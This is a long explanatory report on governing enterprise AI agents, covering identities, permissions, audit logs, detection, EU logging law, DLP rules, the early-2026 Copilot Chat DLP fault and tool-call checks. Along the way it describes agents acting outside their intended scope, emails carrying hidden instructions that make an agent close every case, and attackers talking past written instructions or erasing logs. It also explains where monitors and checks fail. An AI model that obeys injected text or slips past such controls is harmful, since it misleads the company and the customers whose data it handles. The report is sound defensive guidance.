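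Just-in-time access is part of the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a broader proposal by Kurtz and Krawiecka for managing non-human identities. The taxonomy covers six areas: the identities' life cycle from creation to removal, how they authenticate, what they may access, who answers for their actions, supplier security, and conflicts between countries' laws. Most companies already manage the first four for employees, and the proposal largely extends those practices to software.

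The number of these identities makes this a large job. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite ratios of more than 80 and as many as 144 non-human identities for each human one. At those rates, the invented company, with 900 employees, would have between 72,000 and about 130,000. Nearly all would be keys, tokens, devices and scheduled jobs, so the number of agents can't be estimated from these ratios. The team would still have to find its agents among all those identities. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reports a warning that non-human identities are outgrowing the systems that track them.

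### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft now sells a version of the third arrangement called Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent an entry in the directory where a company keeps its employees' accounts. According to Microsoft, the entry has a unique identifier, a display name, and a link to the template that created it. It can also list a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

Microsoft calls the template for agent identities a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company uses a "Sales Assistant Agent" in several sales teams, and each team's agent has its own identity made from the same blueprint. An administrator can apply a rule to all these agents or disable them in one step.

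The agents have no passwords or keys. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for them, so fewer secrets are stored in agents' settings. But anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably act as any agent made from it. According to Microsoft, when an administrator grants an inheritable permission to a blueprint in the company's directory, all of its agents receive it. If one regional sales team's agent needs access to contracts, granting it through the blueprint is quick but also gives access to the other teams' agents.

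Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies a company's access rules, treats the three arrangements differently:

- When an agent works on behalf of an employee, the rules for that employee apply. A rule that selects the agent has no effect, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a web page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.
- When an agent uses its own identity, rules for that identity or its blueprint apply. The only control available is to block access, because an agent can't do what a person does when the system asks for a second proof of identity.
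- Some agents also have a user account, with a mailbox and a place in team chats. Rules for "all users" don't cover these accounts, and neither do rules for the agent's main identity.
- When a program uses an API key, it never asks Entra for a token, so Microsoft says that no Conditional Access rule applies.

These differences could easily mislead an administrator. Suppose she blocks an agent from the finance department's files by selecting its identity. The block works when the agent runs by itself, but not when an employee with access to those files asks it a question, because the agent then requests a token in the employee's name. Microsoft advises customers to write rules for all the access patterns. Conditional Access for agents requires a paid Agent 365 licence.

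Some agents were created without an agent identity. Microsoft explains that Copilot Studio began creating these identities automatically on 18 March 2026, and that Entra treated older agents as ordinary applications. Microsoft first told customers to rebuild the older agents by hand, but to leave their busiest ones alone until it could offer an automatic method. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, customers could start moving agents themselves on 24 August, and automatic moves began in September. Simform, a software company, writes that every new Copilot Studio agent has needed an identity since July. With these changes, all Copilot Studio agents should come to have one.

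A more lasting limit is that Entra controls access only to the resources it protects. The invented company's customer-records application belongs to another vendor and keeps its own list of who may open what. When the agent reads a record there, the application checks that list, and Microsoft's rules don't apply. Registering the agent in Entra would give it a name and a sponsor, but the agent would still need a matching account in the application, with narrow permissions. Microsoft's *MC1300981* (2026) announced a preview in May for Dataverse, Microsoft's own platform for business records, that lets administrators link an agent's identity to a Dataverse user and give that user its own security roles. The customer-records vendor would have to offer something similar.

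Microsoft now offers workflows that automatically transfer an agent's sponsorship when its sponsor changes roles or resigns. A policy in preview notifies owners when an agent has been idle for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. Customers have to turn the policy on.

### How companies set permissions now

In June 2026, Okta, which sells identity software, finished surveying 306 senior security executives. According to its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 21% of their organisations govern agents' access with shared credentials or service accounts that have broad permissions. Another 20% leave that decision to whichever team deployed the agent, and 25% treat agents exactly as they treat people. Okta presents all three as weaknesses, but treating agents like people may be reasonable for a company that uses only delegated access.

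Okta also found that knowing where agents are does little to reduce concern about their permissions. Of all respondents, 81% were concerned about excessive AI access. Among those fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned.

A survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, found a much lower figure for shared credentials. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. Only 3% said their agents share or inherit credentials from users or service accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. About 55% said they require a unique identity for each agent and enforce the rule. Another 32% require unique identities but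 don't consistently enforce this, and some of their agents presumably run on shared accounts. The share of companies with at least one such agent could then be well above Okta's 21%.

In the survey reported in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of respondents are confident that their agents have only the access they need, but only 33% provision agents with least privilege. So at least 61% (94 − 33) are confident without following the practice that would best justify their confidence.

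It is less clear that they are wrong. TechInformed reports that the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat confident". Cequence writes that only a third of companies "have actually made sure" their agents are properly scoped, but the 33% figure covers how companies set up new agents, not whether they check them later. Some of the other two thirds review permissions periodically. A company that starts with broad access and trims it every month may end up with better-scoped agents than one that sets narrow access once and never reviews it.

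The same survey found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. This combines the 29% that reported a measurable effect with the 36% that caught a near miss. The published totals don't show whether these events were less common at organisations that used least privilege.

### The 92% figure

For its 2026 data breach study, IBM worked with the Ponemon Institute to examine 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five (about 120) reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

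The figure alone can't show that missing controls lead to attacks, because it doesn't include the rate among organisations that had no AI incident. If 92% of those organisations also lacked these controls, the figure would give no evidence that having them made a difference.

IBM's figures allow a rough estimate. Only 40% of organisations reported access controls on AI models and data. If that covers all 602, about 361 had no such controls. Subtracting the 110 with an AI incident leaves about 251 of the remaining 482, or 52%. The difference between 92% and 52% is still large, and the comparison is more informative than the 92% alone.

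The association may not be causal, since companies that control access to AI probably also do other things well, such as fixing vulnerable software. The two questions may have defined access controls differently, and almost any control can look improper after an attack. Every company in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the estimate can't be extended to companies in general. The study also counts only attacks on AI systems, so the 92% would not include an agent sending a file to the wrong supplier with permissions the company gave it.

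### Old access or a new kind of identity

Security specialists disagree about how much of the risk from agents is new. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says in a Cloud Security Alliance press release that agents are "a new type of identity and legacy controls don't work". Okta takes a similar view, as do Kurtz and Krawiecka. Cosgrove (2026) instead argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents "amplify existing risks through inherited access".

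Delegated access mostly supports Cosgrove's view. The agent can open every customer record because the sales employee can, and the company could have restricted her access years ago. Dividing the records by territory would limit the agent, the employee and anyone who stole her password. A newer problem is that the company may want to let her do something that it would forbid her agent to do, and a system that identifies both only by her name can't distinguish them. In Microsoft's product, the most common arrangement still uses rules written for people.

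When an agent uses a shared account, the excess access also predates the agent. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the causes of AI-related breaches often included familiar faults, such as compromised connections between applications and badly configured cloud services, though it still recommends new controls for agents. But agents do change how the excess access can be used. A fixed program used a small part of its permissions and only its developers could change what it did, whereas an agent can use any of its permissions at the request of anyone who can type it a message or send it an email.

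An agent with its own identity inherits no permissions, so any excess access comes from a new mistake in granting it permissions. The case for new controls is strongest for these agents, because a fixed list of permissions suits software that follows fixed steps, while an agent chooses its own. Supporters weaken this case when they count other kinds of software as agents. A faulty update to security software caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which Kurtz and Krawiecka blame on "a single ungoverned automated agent". Such an update has little to do with an AI model choosing its own steps.

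Cosgrove's argument explains more of the risk in the first two arrangements, which probably include most embedded agents today. So a company should clean up old access before it buys anything. But cleaning up can't fully fix a shared account. At the invented company, the nightly job and the agent share an account, but only the job needs the bank details and only the agent needs the cases. Removing either permission would break one of the two programs, so the analysts have to give the agent its own account. Administrators were separating accounts for this reason long before AI agents existed. Deciding which customer records the new account may open is harder, and the analysts need the head of customer service to help with that.

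## What the records show, and what analysts can detect

While the analysts at the invented company wait for the customer-records agent to get its own account, the agent keeps working at night under the order-copying job's account. At 2:14 one morning, a restaurant emails that its oven still isn't heating after a repair. The email triggers the agent, which opens the restaurant's record, reads the repair history, concludes that the complaint repeats an earlier one and closes the case as a duplicate.

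When the agent closes a case, the application adds a row to its audit log with the time, the account, the case number and the change from "open" to "closed". The SIEM collects new rows every few minutes and checks them against its rules, one of which raises an alert when an account closes more than 40 cases in an hour. By 2:50 the agent has closed 43, which raises an alert that the first analyst will see at eight.

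The analyst finds 43 nearly identical rows. A faulty batch of ovens may have led to dozens of duplicate complaints, which the agent tidied up correctly. Alternatively, one email may have contained hidden instructions to close every open case, or the nightly job, which uses the same account, may have a bug. She can't tell from the rows which of these happened.

### What an investigator needs

An analyst needs to know who or what started the work, which agent did it, what it read, which tool it called with what values, and what the tool returned. Developers mostly designed business application logs to record which account changed which record, so a typical log covers only part of this list, though Microsoft's log for its Copilot products covers more.

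| What the investigator needs | Typical application log | Microsoft's Copilot log |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the work | The account, which several programs may share | The user, and an ID number for the prompt |
| Which agent acted | Often nothing beyond the account | The agent's ID, name and version |
| What it read | Sometimes, though many logs record only changes | Files, emails and other items, with their sensitivity labels |
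| Which tool it called, with what values | The resulting change, if there was one | The plugins enabled, but no common field for the values sent |
| What came back | Rarely anything | An ID number for the response, and whether each access succeeded |

The last row matters because tool results feed into the agent's later decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes them in its list of what to log for this reason. If a fault caused the repair history to come back empty, closing the case may have been a sensible response to bad data. The list also includes the policy decision behind each action, meaning which rule allowed it and whether a person approved it.

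An account name is weak evidence of who acted. When an agent uses an employee's delegated access, the log may show the employee's name even though the employee took no part in the action. If the agent has its own account, the name identifies the agent but not the task behind each action. An agent may handle thirty emails at once, and the log lists the entries from all thirty chronologically under one name, so the analyst can't tell which email led to which change.

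### What Microsoft's Copilot log holds

The log that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant, also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, each exchange has a record of the user, the time and the application. The record also shows the location and sensitivity label of each file or email that Copilot opened, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. One flag marks prompts that try to get around the model's safety rules, and another marks documents in which Microsoft detected injected instructions.

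The record does not include the text of the conversation. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from the SIEM vendor Splunk, explains that Microsoft left it out deliberately, as it does with the subject and body of emails. Prompts can be very personal, and an intruder who took over an administrator's account could otherwise read everybody's. These are good reasons, but without the text analysts have only a partial view. If Copilot opened a salary file, the log shows that, but not whether the employee asked about salaries or Copilot picked up the file while answering something else.

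Microsoft's documentation is a little confusing about whether the audit log contains the text of conversations. One page reads "prompts and responses are captured in the unified audit log", but the Copilot Studio page explains that the log holds only an ID for the transcript. The text itself is in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can find it with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting legal evidence. They can also view it in Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI, which tries to match each conversation to its log entry. Viewing the text in DSPM requires a special role, which a company may well not give its analysts. Microsoft also tells administrators to wait at least a day for data to appear in DSPM's reports.

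Metadata and text reach a SIEM by different routes. Splunk's software collects the metadata automatically through one of Microsoft's interfaces, but somebody has to search for the text in eDiscovery and export it. Microsoft has also built an interface for exporting Copilot conversations to outside security tools. *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (Office 365 for IT Pros, May 2025) reported that this interface was slow, worked only through an app with its own permission to read the conversations, and required a Copilot licence for the account running the app. Most automatic rules probably run on metadata alone.

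According to Microsoft, audit records last 180 days by default, though the period depends on the customer's licence and settings. Customers with the Premium audit product keep records for a year by default, but only those from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra. Copilot's records carry a different service label, so they should expire after 180 days unless the customer sets a longer period. An investigator looking into an event from eight months ago could then find a record of an employee's login but not of what Copilot read for her.

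The conversation text can be deleted much sooner. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) announced that administrators could set separate retention periods for Copilot and other AI apps, with the rollout due to finish in May. A customer that doesn't want to keep the text can set the period to zero days.

Logging for Microsoft's AI products, including agents built in Copilot Studio, comes with the Standard audit product and starts automatically if the customer has auditing turned on. For other companies' AI applications, the customer has to enable logging and pay extra for it, based on the number of records.

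Copilot Studio records events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and it leaves some channels out of the log. The only usage event it lists is a user's interaction with an agent. An agent triggered by an incoming email has no user in the ordinary sense, so a team should test what such a run records before relying on the log. One action can also produce several entries, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how busy an agent has been.

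### Relying on the vendor's log

The invented company can't add the missing columns to its log. The agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor decides what the log records, how soon customers receive it and how long it is kept.

Customers also have trouble telling when a log is incomplete, because an analyst who finds no entry for a file normally concludes that nobody opened it. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* reports that in 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log failed to record some file reads, and that Microsoft fixed the fault without notifying customers.

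Analysts can easily test the agent's log by having the agent open a harmless marked file every week and checking that the entry appears, but this finds only gaps that affect that kind of request. They can find more gaps by comparing separate records. For example, the company's mail server keeps its own list of outgoing messages, so a message there with no matching entry in the agent's log reveals a gap. The agent's reads are harder to check because the vendor often has the only record of them.

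*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping logs in a hash chain so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence. The paper adds that a centre at NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. This protection is worth having, but it doesn't reveal when the software failed to write an entry in the first place.

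### Fixed rules and normal behaviour

Detection software mostly works by applying fixed rules, or by learning what is normal and raising an alert when something departs from it.

The rule about 40 closed cases treated speed as a sign of misuse, which made sense when only people closed cases, since no employee works that fast. The agent can exceed the limit on any busy night. If the team raises the limit to 200, an intruder or a misdirected agent can close 199 cases unnoticed.

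Rules about forbidden outcomes work better. If the agent must never edit the case of a customer who is suing, the SIEM can detect a violation using only the case number and a list of those customers, however varied the agent's other work is. Microsoft's log would support several rules of this kind, such as an alert whenever it flags an injected instruction or someone changes an agent's login settings. But someone has to foresee each outcome and write a rule for it.

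Rules can also search the text of conversations. Splunk's guide describes giving Copilot known attack prompts from a public collection, exporting the conversations, and searching them for signs such as requests to play a harmful role. This shows that a SIEM can find such prompts once it has the text. The guide does not report how many innocent prompts the searches would flag. The searches would miss an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, because no suspicious prompt would exist.

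The software first builds a baseline of normal behaviour from past activity, then looks for departures from it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests comparing the order of an agent's tool calls, the values it sends, the data it opens and the chain of agents involved with that baseline. Security teams already use this approach to spot employees who behave strangely.

A baseline of normal activity would work very well for the order-copying job, which runs the same few queries every night. The customer-records agent's work varies more. It might spend Monday on cases about broken ovens, then Tuesday on 300 invoice disputes caused by a price change, opening invoices it has never read in an order it has never used. This work is legitimate, but a strict baseline would raise alerts all day. If the team loosens the baseline until the alerts stop, it will accept almost any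 mixture of reading and editing, and may miss a harmful sequence.

A shared account makes this worse by mixing the agent's activity with another program's. It helps to give the agent its own account and to keep a separate baseline for each version, since a vendor's update can suddenly change the agent's behaviour. Microsoft's log has fields for both the agent version and the model version.

Slow changes in an agent's behaviour are harder to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes agents with long-term memory that move away from their intended behaviour over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. A baseline that updates every week would shift along with the agent's behaviour and hide the change. Comparing the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour in the first month might reveal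 the drift, if the log still goes back that far.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take 80,000 actions a day and 8 of them are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

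- Real alerts: 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 a day
- False alerts: 79,992 × 0.005 ≈ 400 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 7.2 ÷ 407.2 ≈ 1.8%

The team would get about 407 alerts a day, of which about 7 would be real. After opening 50 false alerts in a row, an analyst will be tempted to close the next one unread. The detector would also miss five or six harmful actions a week.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, which would be only 2% even if the detector caught all 8. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one in every 11,000 harmless actions. It's hard to see how a baseline could achieve that for an agent whose work changes with each day's email.

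Checking fewer actions is more promising. Suppose only 4,000 of the 80,000 actions change a record or send a message, and these include all 8 harmful ones. The same detector would then raise about 20 false alerts and 7 real ones, so roughly a quarter of the alerts would be real. Assuming that these actions include all the harmful ones is generous, because an agent can also do harm by reading something and showing it to the wrong employee. Still, the example suggests that a team should start by checking the actions that change or send something.

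The result also depends heavily on how common harmful actions are, which few companies can know. With 80 a day instead of 8, about 15% of the original alerts would be real. False alarms tend to come in clusters, which a SIEM can combine, as it did with the 43 closed cases, so an analyst might have to open far fewer than 407 alerts.

### Records that follow the whole task

Better records can help analysts resolve each alert much faster, though they won't change the base rate. Several recent proposals would replace isolated rows with an execution-chain log, which links each step of a task to the request that started it and the steps before it.

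*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes recording eight linked fields for each action, including what the model proposed, the exact command the software ran, and the sources the agent had read. Recording the proposal separately from the command helps analysts find errors introduced between the two. If the model proposed marking a case "waiting for parts" and the software closed it, the fault lies in the software that turns proposals into commands.

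Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning as well. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to capture it, including plans that the agent rejected. The reasoning could help the analyst at the invented company understand why the agent treated 43 cases as duplicates. But a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, so it can't replace a record of what the agent read and did. If a vendor will supply only one, that record is the better choice.

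Each run of an agent also needs its own identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample format in which every entry includes a number for the whole job, a number for the current task, and the number of the task that called it. If bank details from the bookkeeping agent turned up in a draft email, an analyst could start from that agent's entry and follow the numbers back to the customer email that started the job.

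*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same idea formally. It treats a run as a sequence of steps and assigns each step a chain of responsibility, from whatever carried it out back to the person or organisation it was for. A log entry is only a partial observation of one or more steps, so it is useful to ask which facts about a given step an investigator could recover from all the log's entries together. At the invented company, she could recover the time, the account and the change of status for each closed case, but not the person or organisation it was closed for.

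These chains are hardest to maintain when they cross company boundaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent. That works inside one platform. But if the customer-records agent places a parts order with a supplier's agent, each company may hold half of the record and have no right to see the rest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns more generally that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

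Today's agent frameworks record tool calls in different ways and not with audits in mind, so Chu outlines a minimum log format. A shared format would let a team write one rule for several vendors' agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends tailoring the view of the records to the reader, so that an auditor can see which permissions applied while an affected customer sees only what concerns her.

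A full record of what an agent read and wrote would duplicate a company's most sensitive data. To avoid this, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the values an agent sends and receives. An investigator who already has a document can check whether its hash matches the log. But she can't reconstruct an unknown document from its hash, so hashes are more useful for checking a suspected document than for discovering what an agent handled. Hashing also does very little to protect short values such as "closed", since anyone could calculate the hashes of the few possibilities.

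The analyst with 43 closed cases could manage with much less than any of these proposals. With an identifier for the email that started each run, an identifier for the run, and the result of each lookup, the analyst could probably answer the question in a few minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that full provenance, which links each action to everything that influenced it, takes the most resources to record and search. It could be added later.

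### Whether the law requires such logs

Chu overgeneralizes in writing that no current regulation requires this kind of logging and that the EU AI Act "does not mandate agentic action logging". The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. High-risk agents will need logs because the Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents. The list of technologies in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also includes "Agentic AI".

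Chu's narrower claim, that no law requires records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps afterwards, is better supported. Article 12 requires records of events "relevant for" identifying risks and monitoring the system. It sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and even that list covers matters such as the start and end of each use. The text doesn't specify that tool calls are relevant events, but a regulator could reasonably decide that they are, since risky situations in an agent's work are hard to spot without them.

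*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a more demanding view of the same article. It argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. That may well be true, but it is less clear that Article 12 requires anyone to record these failures.

Official standards might eventually settle the question. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies have so far published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

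The duties have not started either. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a vendor updates an embedded agent every month, it could be hard to establish which update counts as a significant change.

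Once the duties apply, companies that use high-risk systems must monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, contains a matching duty for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, and the vendor may hold most of the logs for an embedded agent. Microsoft's default retention period of 180 days would fall just short, because six months is always at least 181 days.

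The invented company's agent answers complaints about ovens, so it is probably not high-risk, and these articles would not require a log even after 2027. They would require one if the company sold in Europe and bought an agent to rank job applicants there. The company will have to ask the customer-records agent's vendor for better records, preferably before renewing the contract.

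## Limiting what an agent may do

At the invented company, the analyst received the alert hours after the customer-records agent had closed the 43 cases. A limit applies before an action takes effect, either blocking it or holding it until someone approves it. This table lists four kinds of limit, roughly in the order they can apply to an agent's action.

| Limit | Who configures it | Who enforces it | What it cannot determine |
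|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in the application | The application's administrator | The vendor's software | Whether a particular use of a permitted tool is proper |
| Data labels and DLP rules | Staff label the data, and security or compliance administrators write the rules | Usually the vendor's software | Whether a label is right, or whether unlabelled data is sensitive |
| Checks on tool calls | Security staff together with the platform's administrator | The agent's platform, on the answer of a checking service | Whether the text of a message is true or wise |
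| Approval steps | The department that owns the work, through the administrator | The vendor's software holds the action and an employee decides | Anything missing from the employee's screen, or that she has no time to read |

### Settings in the application

The setup screen for the customer-records agent has three switches: read records, draft emails and edit cases. If the administrator turns off "edit cases", the agent can't close a case, no matter what instructions a customer puts in an email. But then the agent can't close real duplicate cases either.

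The head of customer service has typed "only discuss the customer's own equipment" into a box for written instructions below the switches. This instruction is much weaker than a switch because the AI model has to interpret it, and an attacker can argue against it in an email. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes relying on such instructions as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". A team should find out which settings the vendor's software enforces and which are only text for the model to read.

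Even an enforced switch controls only whether an agent may use a tool. It doesn't limit which customer the agent may write to, or about what. Suppose a restaurant asks when somebody will repair its oven. The "draft emails" switch lets the agent attach either the restaurant's own repair history or a competitor's to its reply. Only the values that the agent fills in, such as the recipient and the attachment, distinguish a routine reply from a data leak.

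### Data labels and DLP rules

In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps the content of any file or email labelled "Confidential" out of Copilot's answers, though according to Microsoft the item may still appear among the sources Copilot lists. The rule also covers the agents Microsoft builds into Copilot.

Security staff can configure this limit themselves if they have one of several administrator roles, including one that gives no access to employees' conversations with Copilot. They will still need other departments' help deciding how to label data. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* says the work requires compliance, security and data-governance teams to coordinate.

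The rule has exceptions that are easy to miss. It doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP can't scan a file that an employee uploads with a question. Labels are also too coarse for some decisions. At the invented company, every repair history could reasonably be labeled "Confidential", but the agent needs each restaurant's history to answer that restaurant. A rule based on the label would block either all the histories or none.

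A vendor can change its code in ways that strengthen or weaken a rule's protection without the customer editing the rule. Microsoft's software used to look up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, so a rule blocking Copilot from processing labeled files didn't work on files stored elsewhere. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced a change that extends the rule to all storage locations, including local files, with no action by customers.

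### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an embedded assistant, summarised emails that customers had labelled "Confidential", even though they had also written a DLP rule to keep Copilot from processing them. The rule failed in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" in service advisory CW1226324.

- **21 January:** Customers first reported the problem, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The Stack found it unclear whether this date marks the first reports or the update that broke the rule.
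- **3 February:** Microsoft issued the advisory. It had identified the faulty code and started to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem.
- **10 February:** Microsoft dated the problem back to 21 January and said that the fix was still rolling out.
- **18 February:** Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users.
- **20 February:** The fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed.

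Microsoft took at least 13 days to acknowledge the fault, and some customers were still waiting for the fix after 30 days. The public record doesn't include the number of customers or emails affected.

Customers could easily have overlooked the advisory. The Stack reports that it described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about poor summaries. The advisory attracted little notice until BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported on it two weeks later. The Microsoft specialist who writes for Office365ITPros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although the specialist's organisation was on the affected list.

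ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, and that person had normally written the emails in their own Sent Items and Drafts folders.

But it doesn't show whether the rule worked. Mailbox permissions control which people can read an email, while this DLP rule controls whether Copilot can process it. Customers need the rule for emails that the employee can already open, because Copilot can't reach any others. The rule failed for emails in those two folders. Microsoft also says in its statement that its data protection policies "remained intact", which can only mean that the rule was still in the customers' settings, but it concedes that Copilot should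 have excluded the emails.

This kind of failure can do harm even if nobody reads a forbidden email. An employee might ask Copilot to summarise a negotiation, get back terms from a confidential draft, and paste the summary into an unlabelled document for the supplier. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the sent emails presumably contained whole threads, so other people's messages were exposed to Copilot too. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had leaked across boundaries inside organisations.

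Tony Redmond, who leads the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, told The Stack that the bug doesn't make labels and DLP rules bad. That seems right, since the rule kept working in the other folders. But the bug shows that the limits a customer sets depend on the vendor's code. The customers had configured everything correctly, and their settings would not have revealed the failure.

### Testing a rule routinely

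A team can detect such a failure by testing the assistant. An Office365ITPros writer, for example, sent an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. This was the correct result, as the fix had already reached his organisation.

The analysts at the invented company could run a similar test every week, alongside their test of the audit log:

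1. Put a labelled email in each important folder, including Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts, and give each email a different made-up project name.
2. Add an unlabelled email about one more made-up project.
3. Ask the assistant about every project. It should reveal nothing from the labelled emails and summarise the unlabelled one.

The separate folders matter because a test that used only the inbox would have missed the January fault. The unlabelled email shows that the search works; without it, an assistant that can't find any email would pass. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) report a similar mistake in their own product, where a component meant to verify records checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready.

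Microsoft says rule changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so the team should wait before testing an edited rule. Microsoft's simulation mode for DLP rules helps to catch badly written ones, but the rules that failed in January were well written, and only a test of the live assistant would have exposed the fault. A weekly test with the right folders would have exposed it within about seven days.

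### Checks on tool calls

Some platforms let a separate service check each tool call before it runs. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has this feature in preview, and the customer can use Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or its own software as the checking service. According to Microsoft, the platform sends the service the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, the identities of the agent and its user, and the proposed call with all its values. The service returns "allow" or "block". If it blocks the call, the agent stops and the user sees a message.

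A check like this could enforce the rule the invented company needs. The recipient's address must appear on the record of the customer whose email started the task, and every attachment must have that customer's number. A short program can compare these values without inferring the agent's intent. It would allow the draft with the restaurant's own repair history and block the one with the competitor's.

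The program would also block some legitimate replies, for example when a restaurant's owner writes from a private address. It couldn't detect a promise in the email of a free oven that the company never agreed to supply, because the promise is written in ordinary prose. A second AI model could read the prose, but Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead that model in the same way.

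Oswal and Cadeddu argue that agents generally need checks on the values in each call. A gateway can control whether an agent reaches the payments system, but the company usually cares about which payment the agent makes and for how much. The agent composes those values when it makes the call, so nobody can list every combination beforehand. Their system refuses any type of action that the customer has not defined and records the attempt so an administrator can decide whether to define it.

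Both work for Aurite AI, which is developing this system as a product. It is in a few private pilots. The two report no measurements of how well it works, but they are unusually open about its drawbacks. Every action must wait for a decision, and an agent needs several times as much code with the system as without it, although most of that code is reusable. They also say that simpler checks inside the agent are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and no outsider will need proof of what it did. The customer-records agent doesn't meet these conditions because it writes to outsiders, even though it has only three tools.

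Someone must also decide what happens when the checking service fails. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every action, so an outage stops every agent that depends on the service. By default, Copilot Studio runs the tool if no answer arrives within one second, though an administrator can change this to "block". The default suits an agent that answers questions about holiday allowances but is a poor choice for one that sends emails or changes records, because the tool runs unchecked whenever the service is slow.

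The checks have other gaps that a team should know about before relying on them:

- Copilot Studio skips the check for "classic" agents, which don't use a model to plan their steps.
- The service can only allow or block a whole call, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. It can't remove a bank account number and let the rest of an email through.
- Setup requires administrators of both Defender and Microsoft's Power Platform. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if one connector is missing, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but raises no alerts. The SecOps team would then not hear about an attack that Defender had stopped.
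- The checking service receives the values it checks, which can include customers' data, and an outside provider may store them in another region.

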